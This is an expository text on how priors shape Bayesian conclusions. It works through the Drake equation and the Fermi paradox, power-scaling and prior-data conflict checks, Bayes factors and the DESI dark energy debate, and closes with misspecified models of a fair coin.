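The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the factors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add, so one very uncertain factor can account for nearly all the uncertainty in N. Multiplying the means of independent factors gives the correct mean of the product, but it is a mistake to treat that mean as a typical value.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with nine factors that multiply to give the chance that a star has intelligent life. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 civilisations on average. The chance of an empty galaxy is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100 civilisations, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises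 to 21% because several factors can be low at once.

For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues reviewed what scientists know about each factor and chose these distributions:

| Factor | Distribution |
|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| f_p, stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e, habitable planets per system | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l, habitable planets with life | 1 − e^(−x), where log x is normal, with median x = 1 and a standard deviation of 50 |
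| f_i, of those, with intelligence | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c, of those, detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| L, years detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

Here x is the average number of times life would begin on a habitable planet. They sampled at random from these distributions and found a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. N was below 1 for the galaxy in 52% of samples and for the observable universe in 38%, and they describe these as the cases in which we are alone. They also ran a version that drew each factor at random from estimates other researchers had published. In that version, the chance that we are alone was about 30% for the galaxy and 8% for the observable universe.

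Two later teams could not quite reproduce the main figures. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, got 48% for the galaxy and 26% for the observable universe. The software company Lumina also got 48%, and looked through the original code without finding the cause of the difference. It probably comes from the unit of the standard deviation for log x, which is given as 50. If the 50 is in natural logarithms, or about 22 powers of ten, the results are 48% and 26%. If it means 50 powers of ten, they are 52% and 39%, with a median close to 0.3.

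All these percentages follow deductively from the authors' statement of what they don't know. If someone can't say whether life begins on nearly every habitable planet or on almost none, an empty sky should not surprise them. Anyone who accepts distributions this wide as reasonable no longer faces a paradox, because the paradox depended on confidence that N is large. But this result does not measure how many civilisations exist. By Lumina's calculation, the same distributions give a 1.9% chance of more than 100 million civilisations in the galaxy.

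### The distribution for life's origin

Even with the narrower reading of the 50, f_l accounts for about 96% of the variance in the logarithm of N. The table below changes only the distribution of f_l and keeps the other six. Lumina calculated the first two figures for the galaxy. The rest follow from the same model, assuming the observable universe has about 70 billion times as many stars as the galaxy.

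| Assumption about f_l | N below 1 in the galaxy | N below 1 in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Life begins on every habitable planet | 10% | 0% |
| Beta(1,10), with a mean of 9% | 23% | almost 0% |
| Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 26% | 0% |
| Log-normal x, 22 powers of ten | 48% | 26% |
| Log-normal x, 50 powers of ten | 52% | 39% |

The claim about the galaxy is fairly robust, since a chance of 10% to 26% would still make silence unsurprising. The claim about the observable universe depends entirely on very small values of f_l. Even with the other six factors at their lowest values, N for the observable universe would be below 1 only if life began on fewer than about one or two in a million habitable planets.

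Sandberg and colleagues defend the wide range by breaking x into a rate per unit of volume, the volume available and the time available. Life might have needed an ocean or only pockets of brine in ice, so the volume could vary by more than 20 powers of ten. The rate could vary by more than 100 powers of ten, because the first self-copying molecule might have required a long sequence of parts to assemble by chance. They left out life's early start on Earth because that evidence is subject to a selection effect.

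Lumina considers this range implausibly large. The middle half of the distribution for x runs from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴ origins per planet, so f_l is almost always very close to 0 or very close to 1. Widening the range affects the two ends differently, because f_l can't exceed 1 but can get arbitrarily close to 0. If chemists thought of another way life might begin, f_l could only go up. But an analyst who treated the new idea as added uncertainty and widened the distribution would find an empty universe more probable.

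Wide uncertainty about chemistry gives some support to the all-or-nothing shape, though it does not excuse that second mistake. Kipping and Lewis recount a thought experiment by Edwin Jaynes about an unknown compound and many beakers of water. Before trying any of them, we should expect the compound to dissolve in nearly all the beakers or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if conditions were so close to the threshold for dissolving that the small differences between beakers changed the outcome. Habitable planets differ far more than beakers do, but Kipping and Lewis reply that we still have no reason to expect those differences to straddle an unknown threshold.

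They derive the same shape from a model of births and deaths. Let b be the rate at which civilisations appear at an unoccupied site, divided by the rate at which existing ones die out. In a steady state, the fraction of sites that are occupied is

F = b ÷ (1 + b).

If b has a log-uniform prior, the density of F is proportional to 1/(F(1−F)), which is Haldane's prior and peaks at 0 and 1. For example, if b ranges from 10⁻¹² to 10¹², F has only a 17% chance of being between 1% and 99%. Kipping and Lewis rule out a nearly full galaxy because we see no sign of one, and because Earth had no technology for most of its history. A search can then be expected to succeed only if b happens to be close to 1.

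The argument for two peaks doesn't determine how much probability each should have. Sandberg and colleagues set the median of x at one origin per planet, which puts half the distribution on each side. However much they widened the distribution, the chance that N is below 1 in the observable universe could never exceed 50%. They also describe another version of f_l, with separate distributions for the rate, volume and time. Lumina found that this version puts 84% of the probability near zero and gives an 84% chance that N is below 1 in the galaxy.

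A prior with nearly all its weight at two extremes can change quickly when new evidence arrives. Lumina calculated that finding microbes on Saturn's moon Titan that arose separately from life on Earth would lower the chance that N is below 1 in the galaxy from 48.5% to 6.6%, partly because moons would then count as places where life could begin.

### Where the low values stop

In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Lacki (2016) looks for a less arbitrary way to deal with very small probabilities. He discusses an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that uses a log-uniform prior on the chance P that intelligence arises on a suitable planet. The observable universe has about 10²¹ such planets, so we are probably not alone if P is above 10⁻²¹. Tegmark saw no reason for the range of P to end there rather than at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or lower, and concluded that we are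 probably alone.

Lacki objects that the argument leaves the lower limit undefined. Physics allows only a finite number of arrangements of the observable universe, which suggests a limit of about 10 to the power −10¹²². With a log-uniform prior down to that limit, the prior probability of aliens is around 10⁻¹²². No evidence could persuade someone who holds this prior, because even if a spaceship landed, a hallucination would be a more probable explanation.

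Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If there are k independent conditions, each met with probability 1/2, the probability of meeting them all is P = 2⁻ᵏ. P is about one in a thousand for ten conditions and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. If we don't know even the order of magnitude of k, the prior should be roughly flat on the logarithm of k, which means on the logarithm of the logarithm of P. With a lower limit on P based on the number of possible genomes, this prior gives an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe.

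Other choices of lower limit, and of how many chances each planet gets, give between 1.4% and 47%, with the limit from physics giving 1.4%. So the answer still depends on the prior's lower limit, but far less than with a log-uniform prior. Someone who starts at 1.4% could still change their mind.

### Published guesses and independent factors

The version based on published estimates faces a different objection, that collecting more guesses shows how opinions vary but may add no information about planets. Prantzos calls assigning values to the Drake factors a "rather meaningless" game, because nobody has a theory of how life, intelligence or technology emerges. Kipping and Lewis note that students' guesses for the last four factors are typically as reasonable as anyone else's. The collection may also contain errors. One critic traced six of the lowest values for f_l and f_i to their sources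 and judged that four were misreported.

Sandberg and colleagues reply that they used the literature as a record of opinion. They think it is biased towards optimism, since people who doubt that aliens exist seldom publish estimates. If even these opinions, taken as a range, leave a 30% chance that N is below 1 in the galaxy, then confidence in a crowded galaxy was never justified. This is a good answer to the researchers who published those estimates, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt 30% as their own probability.

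Drawing each factor separately also combines one author's low f_l with another's high L, even if neither would have accepted that combination. Sandberg and colleagues did this on purpose because they suspected that some authors had chosen their values together, perhaps without noticing, to reach a total they already found plausible.

The main model assumes independence too. A small example shows what this can do. Let N be a billion times the product of two fractions, each log-uniform between 10⁻⁶ and 1:

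| Relation between the fractions | Mean of N | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 million | 12.5% |
| Always equal | 36 million | 25% |
| One high exactly when the other is low | 1,000 | 0% |

The distribution of each fraction is the same in every row. For real planets, the correlation between f_l and f_i could be positive or negative. Conditions that favour life might also favour intelligence, which would make both extremes of N more probable. But the simplest genetic systems might arise easily and then evolve poorly, which would pair a high f_l with a low f_i. Sandberg and colleagues answer that Drake divided the process into stages that are naturally independent, and that the correlations they examined were unlikely to overturn their conclusion. Because f_l spans so many powers of ten, correlating it with a factor that spans only two or three has little effect on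 the total spread of N.

### What silence adds

The calculation so far leaves out the observation behind the Fermi paradox, that we have detected no other civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues updated their main result on four versions of this observation. The last column gives the factor by which each version multiplies the odds that N is below 1 in the galaxy.

| Observation | Chance that N is below 1 | Effect on the odds |
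|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | |
| No signal from about 1,000 stars | 53% | 1.04 |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 1.2 |
| No sign of engineering on the scale of a galaxy | 66% | 1.8 |
| No lasting settlement near Earth | 99.6% | 230 |

Radio searches have covered too little for us to learn much from them. The large update in the last row requires further assumptions about how often civilisations spread between stars, how fast they spread and how long their settlements last. Lumina came close to the other results but could not match the shape of this one.

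Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the total number of civilisations is the wrong quantity for judging what a lack of radio signals means, because signals must cross the distance and arrive while we are listening. If the galaxy held 36,000 civilisations, as in the earlier example, there would be fewer than one, on average, within 500 light-years of Earth. They simulated planets that pass at random through four stages, from no life to technology, and counted a contact only if a signal reached Earth during the past 65 years. Across a wide range of settings, the median chance of contact was below 42%. It was below 6% when planets typically took as long as Earth, about 4.5 billion years, to reach the last stage. These medians depend on the ranges they chose, as the 52% does, but signals have to cross the distance whatever the value of N. Hearing no radio signals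 is therefore weak evidence against a galaxy with thousands of civilisations, unless those civilisations travel between stars.

Some writers also read the silence as a warning. If almost no planet produces a civilisation that spreads across space, some step along the way must be very hard to pass. The economist Robin Hanson called this step the Great Filter. It could lie in our past, for example at the origin of life, or in our future. In the model of Sandberg and colleagues, silence lowers the estimate of f_l much more than that of L, because f_l was far more uncertain. When the factors are independent and their logarithms have normal distributions, each factor's share of the total drop, measured in logarithms, equals its share of the total variance. The reassurance about our future therefore also comes from the wide prior on life's origin. In *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and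 the Future of Humanity*, Verendel and Häggström examined the related claim that finding alien life would be bad news for humanity, and found that whether it holds depends critically on the prior.

### Counting ourselves

Baak and Snoek object that the model ignores the one civilisation we know about. In many of its samples, the expected number n of civilisations in the observable universe is far below one, which makes our own existence very improbable. The chance of at least one civilisation is 1 − e^(−n), which is 5% when n is 0.051. When they discarded all samples below that limit, the chance of n below 1 dropped from 26% to 2.4%. The corresponding chance for the galaxy dropped only from 48% to 32%. Weighting each sample by 1 − e^(−n), as Bayes' rule requires, instead of using a cut-off lowers the 2.4% to about 0.7%.

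An expected number of civilisations (n) below 1 also doesn't mean we are alone. Baak and Snoek calculate that if n is exactly 1 and at least one civilisation exists, there is a 42% chance that there is another.

They accept that their result rests on Whitmire's disputed premise that our existence is informative. Kipping and Lewis side with Carter and call our existence useless as data. Brewer and colleagues take a position between the two, counting the existence of at least one observer somewhere as evidence. But that observer need not be in the part of the universe that we can see. Lacki points out that in an infinite universe, intelligent life is certain to exist somewhere as long as its probability on each planet is above zero. If the whole universe is a million times as large as the observable part, the lower limit on n falls from 0.051 to about 5 in 100 million. Most of the samples that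 Baak and Snoek would exclude fall between those two values, so they become possible again.

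## Checking how much of a result came from the prior

For the Drake equation, Lumina found the decisive assumption by changing one distribution at a time and recalculating. Analysts can check any Bayesian result in similar ways, but Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues note in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) that applied studies seldom report doing so. A sensible first check needs no data.

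### Simulating data from the prior

In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws a value of the parameter from the prior, simulates data from the model with that value, and repeats this a few thousand times. The analyst then judges whether the simulated data look possible.

For the valve tested 20 times, a flat prior on the failure rate makes every number of failures from 0 to 20 equally probable, so the valve fails at least ten times in 52% of simulated sets of 20 tests. Under the Jeffreys prior, it fails all 20 times in 13% of sets. Few engineers would expect a valve to fail this often, so they know more than either prior contains. A Beta(1,99) prior, with an expected failure rate of 1%, gives no failures in 83% of sets.

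The check can't detect a difference between priors that wouldn't show up in the data. A valve that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 98.0% chance of surviving 20 trials, and one that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 99.8% chance. The simulated tests therefore look much the same whichever rate the prior favours, although the difference matters to anyone who relies on the valve every day. For the same reason, the check can't test how a prior divides probability among values of a non-identified parameter.

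### Plotting the result and trying other priors

After collecting the data, the analyst can plot the prior, the likelihood and the posterior on the same axes. Suppose the prior for an effect is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a single measurement gives 2 with a standard error of 2. The posterior has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.89. The posterior is only 11% narrower than the prior, and their curves largely overlap.

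If the measurement had been 5 with a standard error of 1, the posterior would have a mean of 2.5 and a 95% range of 1.1 to 3.9. That range excludes both the centre of the prior and the measurement. Anyone who saw only the posterior might take it for a precise finding, but the plot would show that it averages a prior and a measurement that are far apart.

When a model has several parameters, a plot of only one can still mislead. It would for the earlier unknowns a and b, because the data fixed only their total.

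The next check is to repeat the analysis with other defensible priors. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software for documenting priors in clinical trials and demonstrates it on an invented cancer trial in which 18 of 40 patients respond to treatment. One expert's prior for the response rate has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and another's has a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 10. After the trial, their estimates are 38% and 44%.

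These estimates are fairly close, but a decision could still depend on which expert we ask. The probability that the response rate exceeds 30% is 93% under the first prior and 99% under the second. If the company had promised to continue the trial only at 95% or more, it would have to stop under the first prior but not the second. Penn pools the two priors with equal weight, which gives about 97% and hides the disagreement.

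Statisticians who work on clinical trials often repeat the analysis with a sceptical prior, centred on no benefit, and an enthusiastic one, centred on a benefit. If the treatment still appears to work under the sceptical prior, the result is hard to attribute to optimism. But the comparison covers only the priors the analyst tries, and an analyst can make any result look stable by choosing alternatives close to the original.

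### Power-scaling

Kallioinen and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require anyone to think of another prior. The analyst raises the prior or the likelihood to a power and watches how the posterior moves:

new posterior ∝ prior^α × likelihood^β.

When α and β are both 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Squaring a normal prior halves its variance, which doubles its weight. Squaring the likelihood has the same effect as counting every observation twice.

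In the example with a measurement of 2, the prior has weight 1 and the measurement has weight 1/4 (one divided by the variance in each case). The posterior mean is the weighted average:

(1 × 0 + ¼ × 2) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 0.40.

Doubling the weight of the prior gives 0.5 ÷ 2.25, or 0.22. Doubling the weight of the data gives 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. The table compares this case with two others and shows standard deviations in brackets.

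| Prior | Measurement | Posterior | Prior doubled | Data doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) | 2 (2) | 0.40 (0.89) | 0.22 (0.67) | 0.67 (0.82) |
| 0 (10) | 5 (1) | 4.95 (1.00) | 4.90 (0.99) | 4.98 (0.71) |
| 0 (1) | 5 (1) | 2.50 (0.71) | 1.67 (0.58) | 3.33 (0.58) |

In the second row, doubling the prior changes almost nothing, while doubling the data narrows the posterior considerably, which is what an analyst hopes to see. In the third row, both changes move the mean by more than a standard deviation, in opposite directions, because the prior and the measurement disagree. In the first row the means also move apart, but by less relative to the posterior's width. The spread is a clearer sign there that the prior is stronger than the measurement, since it falls by 25% when the prior is doubled and by only 9% when the data are doubled.

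Power-scaling takes little computation because it reuses the random draws that usually represent a posterior on a computer. To raise the prior to the power α, the software weights each draw by prior(θ)^(α−1), and it warns the user if these weights become unreliable. Kallioinen and colleagues measure how far the posterior moves on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat a sensitivity of 0.05 or more as worth investigating. For a standard normal posterior, a sensitivity of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles.

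One of their cases shows why a single check isn't enough. They predicted people's body fat from 13 easy measurements, such as height and wrist circumference, and gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both the prior and the posterior looked reasonable in preliminary predictive checks. Power-scaling then gave a prior sensitivity of 0.12 for the wrist coefficient and no more than 0.03 for any other. Wrist circumference varies much less between people than abdomen circumference (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so its coefficient has to be larger to have a comparable effect, and the prior was pulling it towards zero. With priors scaled to the spread of each measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior sensitivity disappeared.

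Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the warnings stop. They changed this prior because they hadn't meant it to be informative. If it had expressed real knowledge about wrists, its conflict with the data would have been a finding to report.

Power-scaling can't detect sensitivity to a flat prior, because a flat prior raised to any power is still flat. For the valve, the check would show no sensitivity to the prior, yet replacing the flat prior with the Jeffreys prior lowers the expected failure rate from 4.5% to 2.4%. Power-scaling also can't move the limits of a prior, because the prior is zero outside them and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It would therefore not have revealed the effect of the 20 °C ceiling on climate sensitivity.

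### Testing for conflict between prior and data

In 2006, Evans and Moshonov proposed a formal test of whether the prior and the data disagree. As Evans and Zheng (2026) describe it in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, the analyst uses the prior to calculate the probability of every possible outcome, then adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that were no more probable than the one observed. A small total means the data would have surprised someone who held that prior. As data accumulate, a small total indicates that the true value lies in the tails of the prior.

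If the prior and the measurement error are both normal, the variance of the predicted measurement is the prior's variance plus the square of the measurement's standard error. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A measurement of 2 with a standard error of 2 is then 0.9 standard deviations from the prediction, and the probability of a measurement at least that far away in either direction is 37%. For a measurement of 5 with a standard error of 1, the distance is 3.5 standard deviations and the probability is 0.04%.

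With thin data, the test often misses a bad prior. Suppose the true value is 3, three standard deviations from the centre of the prior, and the standard error is again 2. The total falls below 5% only if the measurement is more than 4.4 from zero, which happens about a quarter of the time. A very wide prior also passes easily, because few measurements would be extreme under it.

Running several tests for conflict between the prior and the data adds less evidence than it seems to. Penn's software reports five measures of conflict, but Penn points out that all five come from the distance between the prior and the data relative to their spreads, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. A conflict may mean that the prior is wrong, but the model may also be wrong, or the data may be unusual by chance.

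### Reporting the change instead of the result

Evans and Zheng also recommend reporting how far the data moved each value's probability. Their relative belief ratio is

posterior(θ) ÷ prior(θ) = likelihood(θ) ÷ probability of the data.

A ratio above 1 is evidence for a value, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The values with ratios above 1 form the "plausible region". For the measurement of 2 with a standard error of 2, it runs from about 0 to 4. The ratio peaks at 1.67, so the measurement raised the density of any value by at most two-thirds. If the likelihood were flat, every ratio would be 1 and the plausible region would be empty.

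The relative belief ratio always peaks where the likelihood does. Here that is at 2, although the posterior mean is 0.40. In the survey on beautiful parents, it would peak at a difference of 8 percentage points, which no demographer would believe. Relative belief separates the evidence from the prior but doesn't replace the posterior, so Evans and Zheng also report the posterior probability of the plausible region.

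Evans and Zheng apply the method to particle physics, where a detector counts events from a possible new particle together with background events. In one simulation, ten runs give 57 events. If physicists are 95% sure that the background is between 0.5 and 1.5 events per run, the plausible region for the new particle is 3.2 to 6.3 events per run, and there is overwhelming evidence against a rate of zero. If they are equally sure that the background is between 4.5 and 5.5, the region is 0 to 1.9, and the ratio for zero is 1.76, which is evidence that there is no new particle. As with a and b, the data determine only the sum of the two rates. The conflict test also applies to the sum, so it can't show which of the two priors is wrong. Evans and Zheng suggest measuring the background in a separate experiment.

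A real example is KARMEN, an experiment that searched for neutrinos changing from one type to another. Its first stage recorded no events when physicists expected 2.88 from the background alone. Evans and Zheng tried 20 priors for the signal and found that the upper end of the plausible region ranged from 0.73 to 2.74 events. The second stage recorded 11 events against an expected background of 12.3. The upper end then ranged only from 0.49 to 0.73, so the choice of prior mattered less.

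Evans and Zheng call the evidence for no signal "decisive", which seems too strong. They report ratios of about 1.2 to 1.3 for zero signal, and their stated inputs give 1.4 to 1.8 for the second stage. They base the claim on a separate measure of strength, the posterior probability that the true value has a ratio no higher than zero's. That measure will be close to 1 whenever zero is the best-supported value, even if the data support it only weakly.

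### Counting the prior in observations

Readers who find densities hard to judge may find it easier to think of the prior as a number of observations, like the imaginary tosses in a Beta prior. For a normal prior, that number is the variance of one measurement divided by the variance of the prior. With a standard error of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the prior is worth four measurements averaging 0. Adding one measurement of 2 gives an average of 2/5, the same 0.40 as before.

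The same idea helps when the prior comes from earlier data. Analysts who only partly trust an old study can raise its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which produces a "power prior". *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximate size of such a prior as the power times the number of old observations, so 200 old patients at a power of 0.1 count as about 20.

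These numbers depend only on the prior and the model, so they are the same whether the prior is right or wrong. In *Being an informed Bayesian*, Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) propose a measure that also depends on the true value. They ask how many observations an analyst with a default prior would need to reach the same average uncertainty. The table shows the results for ten measurements with a standard error of 2, a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a flat default prior, with uncertainty measured as the average squared distance of the posterior from the true value.

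| True value | Ten measurements with this prior are worth | Contribution of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | −5.5 |

If the true value is one standard deviation from the centre of the prior, the prior adds exactly as much information as it appears to, the equivalent of four measurements. At two standard deviations it adds nothing, and at four it has the same effect as discarding more than half of the data. The analyst doesn't know the true value, so Reimherr and colleagues estimate it from the data and repeat the calculation on many small subsamples. This works for large samples but not for a single observation.

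### Why Bayes factors depend on the width of the prior

A prior can barely change an estimate and still determine a Bayes factor. Suppose we measure an effect of 3 with a standard error of 1. One hypothesis fixes the effect at zero, and the other allows it to be any size, with a normal prior centred on zero. The table gives the Bayes factor for an effect over no effect.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate if there is an effect | Bayes factor |
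|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.70 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.09 |

Between the second row and the last, the estimate changes by 1%, while the Bayes factor goes from 8.6 in favour of an effect to 11 against it. This is the Lindley–Bartlett effect. If the prior becomes ten times as wide, about nine-tenths of it covers values that fit the data very poorly. The average of the likelihood over the prior therefore falls to about a tenth of its previous value, and so does the Bayes factor for an effect. The estimate barely changes because Bayes' rule rescales the posterior to a total of 1, which cancels this factor.

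Even with more data, the Bayes factor still depends on the width of the prior. More data make the likelihood narrower, but its average over the prior still depends on how much of the prior lies where the likelihood is low. If the prior is flat over an unlimited range, the Bayes factor is undefined or meaningless, even though the estimate may be fine.

When the likelihood is narrow and both priors are flat, analysts can correct for the prior's width by hand, because doubling its range halves the average likelihood. In harder cases, they have usually had to run the calculation again for each prior. Hu and McEwen (2026) avoid this in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* by reusing the draws from the first analysis. They weight each draw by the new prior divided by the old one, resample the draws with those weights, and estimate the new average likelihood from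 the result.

One test of the method used r, the strength of gravitational waves from the early universe, because cosmologists have argued over whether to give it a log-uniform or a flat prior. Changing from a log-uniform prior between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 to a flat prior between 0 and 1 lowered the average likelihood by a factor of about 17 in a full recalculation, and about 15 with the new method. The full recalculation took 1,056 hours of processor time, and the new method took 10 minutes. Raising the lower end of the log-uniform range to 10⁻⁵ lowered the average likelihood by only about a fifth.

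The method fails if the new prior favours values that the original draws hardly cover. Hu and McEwen detect this with a standard diagnostic of the weights, which in their tests flagged the cases where the estimate was wrong. When the diagnostic flags a problem, they recommend a full recalculation.

### Whether dark energy is changing

Cosmologists have recently disagreed over a result in which the width of the prior matters. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies and uses a characteristic spacing between them to measure how the universe has expanded. In the standard theory, dark energy, which makes the expansion accelerate, has a constant density. A rival model lets the density change, which takes two more parameters, w₀ for dark energy's present behaviour and wₐ for how that behaviour has evolved. The standard theory is the single point w₀ = −1, wₐ = 0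 in this model.

The DESI team reported that their second data release, combined with other observations, favoured dark energy that changes over time by up to 4.2 standard deviations (σ). In *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026) calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations of data, with flat priors from −3 to 1 for w₀ and from −3 to 2 for wₐ. The microwave background in the table is light left over from the early universe, and the supernovae are exploding stars whose distance can be worked out from their brightness.

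| Data | DESI team's result | Bayes factor for changing dark energy |
|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7σ | 0.23 |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1σ | 0.57 |
| The same, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ | 0.18 |
| The same, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8σ | 3.9 |
| The same, with Dark Energy Survey supernovae, old calibration | 4.2σ | 28 |
| The same, with Dark Energy Survey supernovae, new calibration | not given | 0.74 |

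The second row shows the Lindley–Bartlett effect. At its best-fitting values, the changing model gives the data about 520 times the probability that the standard theory does, but averaging over the whole prior reduces that ratio to 0.57.

Ong and colleagues took their prior ranges from the DESI team, and no theory of dark energy singles them out. Halving the range of w₀ could raise the factor from 0.57 to at most 1.1, which would reverse the direction of the evidence but leave it negligible. To reach a factor of 10, the prior would have to cover an area about one-eighteenth as large and still include the values that the data favour. Someone could fairly claim strong evidence from such a small region if a theory had predicted it in advance, but not if they chose it after seeing the data.

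Other analyses have varied the priors directly. *No evidence for phantom crossing* (2026) rescaled the ranges of w₀ and wₐ together and found that moderate changes made little difference, while very wide ranges lowered the support for dark energy that changes over time. *Does DESI prefer Damped Oscillating Dark Energy over Cosmological constant?* (2026) cut away the unused parts of the prior for a different model, in which dark energy oscillates. This raised the average likelihood by about 10% with some datasets and by a factor of about 2.7 with others.

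Approximate methods can hide how much a result depends on the prior. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) used an approximate criterion and found a "strong" preference for dark energy that changes over time, whereas a full Bayesian calculation on similar data found none. The paper concludes that the approximation may penalise the extra parameters too little.

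The DESI team's figures and the Bayes factors also measure different things. A result of 3.1σ means that data this far from the standard theory would be rare if the theory were true, but it doesn't give a probability for the rival. Ong and colleagues regard the dependence on the prior as a useful safeguard, because a more flexible model then needs stronger data to support it. This is true only if the width of the prior reflects what the model really allowed.

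The largest change in the table came from recalibrating one supernova catalogue. This lowered the Bayes factor for evolving dark energy from 28 to 0.74, far more than halving a prior's range could. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) had already traced the preference for evolving dark energy to a disagreement between that catalogue and DESI. Under the standard theory, the two differed by 2.95σ with the old calibration and 1.96σ with the new one. A model with evolving dark energy could accommodate the disagreement, which made it look better supported.

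A Bayes factor of 0.74 lowers a 50% prior probability that dark energy is changing to 43%, so those data left the question open, as have newer observations. In September, Lea (2026) reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae adds to the evidence for change. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard theory. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. To compare these results with the earlier ones, readers need the Bayes factor, the prior behind it and the calibration of the supernovae.

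### What a stable answer can hide

Ong and colleagues found the calibration problem by comparing data sets with each other. No choice of prior for w₀ and wₐ would have revealed it. A sensitivity check varies only what the analyst thought to vary, so an answer may stay the same because all the versions share an assumption.

We can't say how likely the range of answers across priors is to contain the truth, because the priors may share a mistake. All the priors for the valve assume that its failure rate is constant. If the seal wears out after a thousand uses, 20 trials of a new valve will not show it, and the result could still pass every check in this section. Priors from several experts can also agree because the experts read the same studies.

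### What to include in a report

According to Penn, draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2026 asks companies to show that a trial's conclusions hold under other priors, but doesn't prescribe how. For an analysis of thin data, a report should include at least:

- the full prior, with its scale, its limits and the evidence behind it;
- a plot of the prior, likelihood and posterior for the main quantity;
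- the answer under other defensible priors, including one that a critic of the conclusion would accept;
- the results of power-scaling and the conflict test, and any changes the analyst made after seeing them;
- the size of the prior in equivalent observations, where the model allows it;
- every Bayes factor at several prior widths;
- the assumptions that all versions of the analysis share;
- the likelihood or the code, so that readers can use their own priors.

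## When the model itself may be wrong

If a model is misspecified, no setting of its parameters describes how the data really arise, so changing the prior can't fix it. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, which can put most of its probability on a narrow range of settings even though all of them are false.

### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but an analyst considers only two models of it, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with a 0.6 chance. The two are equally wrong, so we might hope that the analyst would stay undecided. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds,

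odds of 0.6 against 0.4 = 1.5^(heads − tails).

In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10. With 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 1.5^10, or 58 to 1, and the analyst is 98% sure that the chance of heads is 0.6. One of the two models gets at least this far ahead in 37% of all runs of 100 tosses. More data make the problem worse:

| Tosses | Typical gap between heads and tails | Odds at that gap | Runs in which one model leads by at least 58 to 1 |
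|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 58 to 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 430,000 to 1 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 93% |

The gap between heads and tails grows only as the square root of the number of tosses, so the share of heads gets closer to one half. But the odds between the two models depend on the size of the gap, not on its share of the tosses. Chance determines which model the odds favor, and another analyst with a new run of 10,000 tosses could become just as certain of the other model.

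Thin data can be enough to choose between two wrong models but too weak to show that both are wrong. With 100 tosses, the winning model predicts 60 heads, give or take 5, so the observed 55 is unremarkable, and a fair coin gives the data almost exactly the same probability. With 10,000 tosses, anyone who compared the winning model with the data would reject it, because it predicts 6,000 heads, give or take 49, and the coin has landed heads about 5,050 times.

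When two models are nearly equally wrong, the worse one can stay far ahead for a long time. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.51, a model that puts it at 0.6 is slightly closer than one that puts it at 0.4, and will eventually win. But after 2,500 tosses, the 0.4 model is still ahead about 16% of the time, typically by thousands to one. An analyst could avoid this by allowing any chance of heads from 0 to 1, which would include the true value, but in real problems nobody knows which possibility has been left out.

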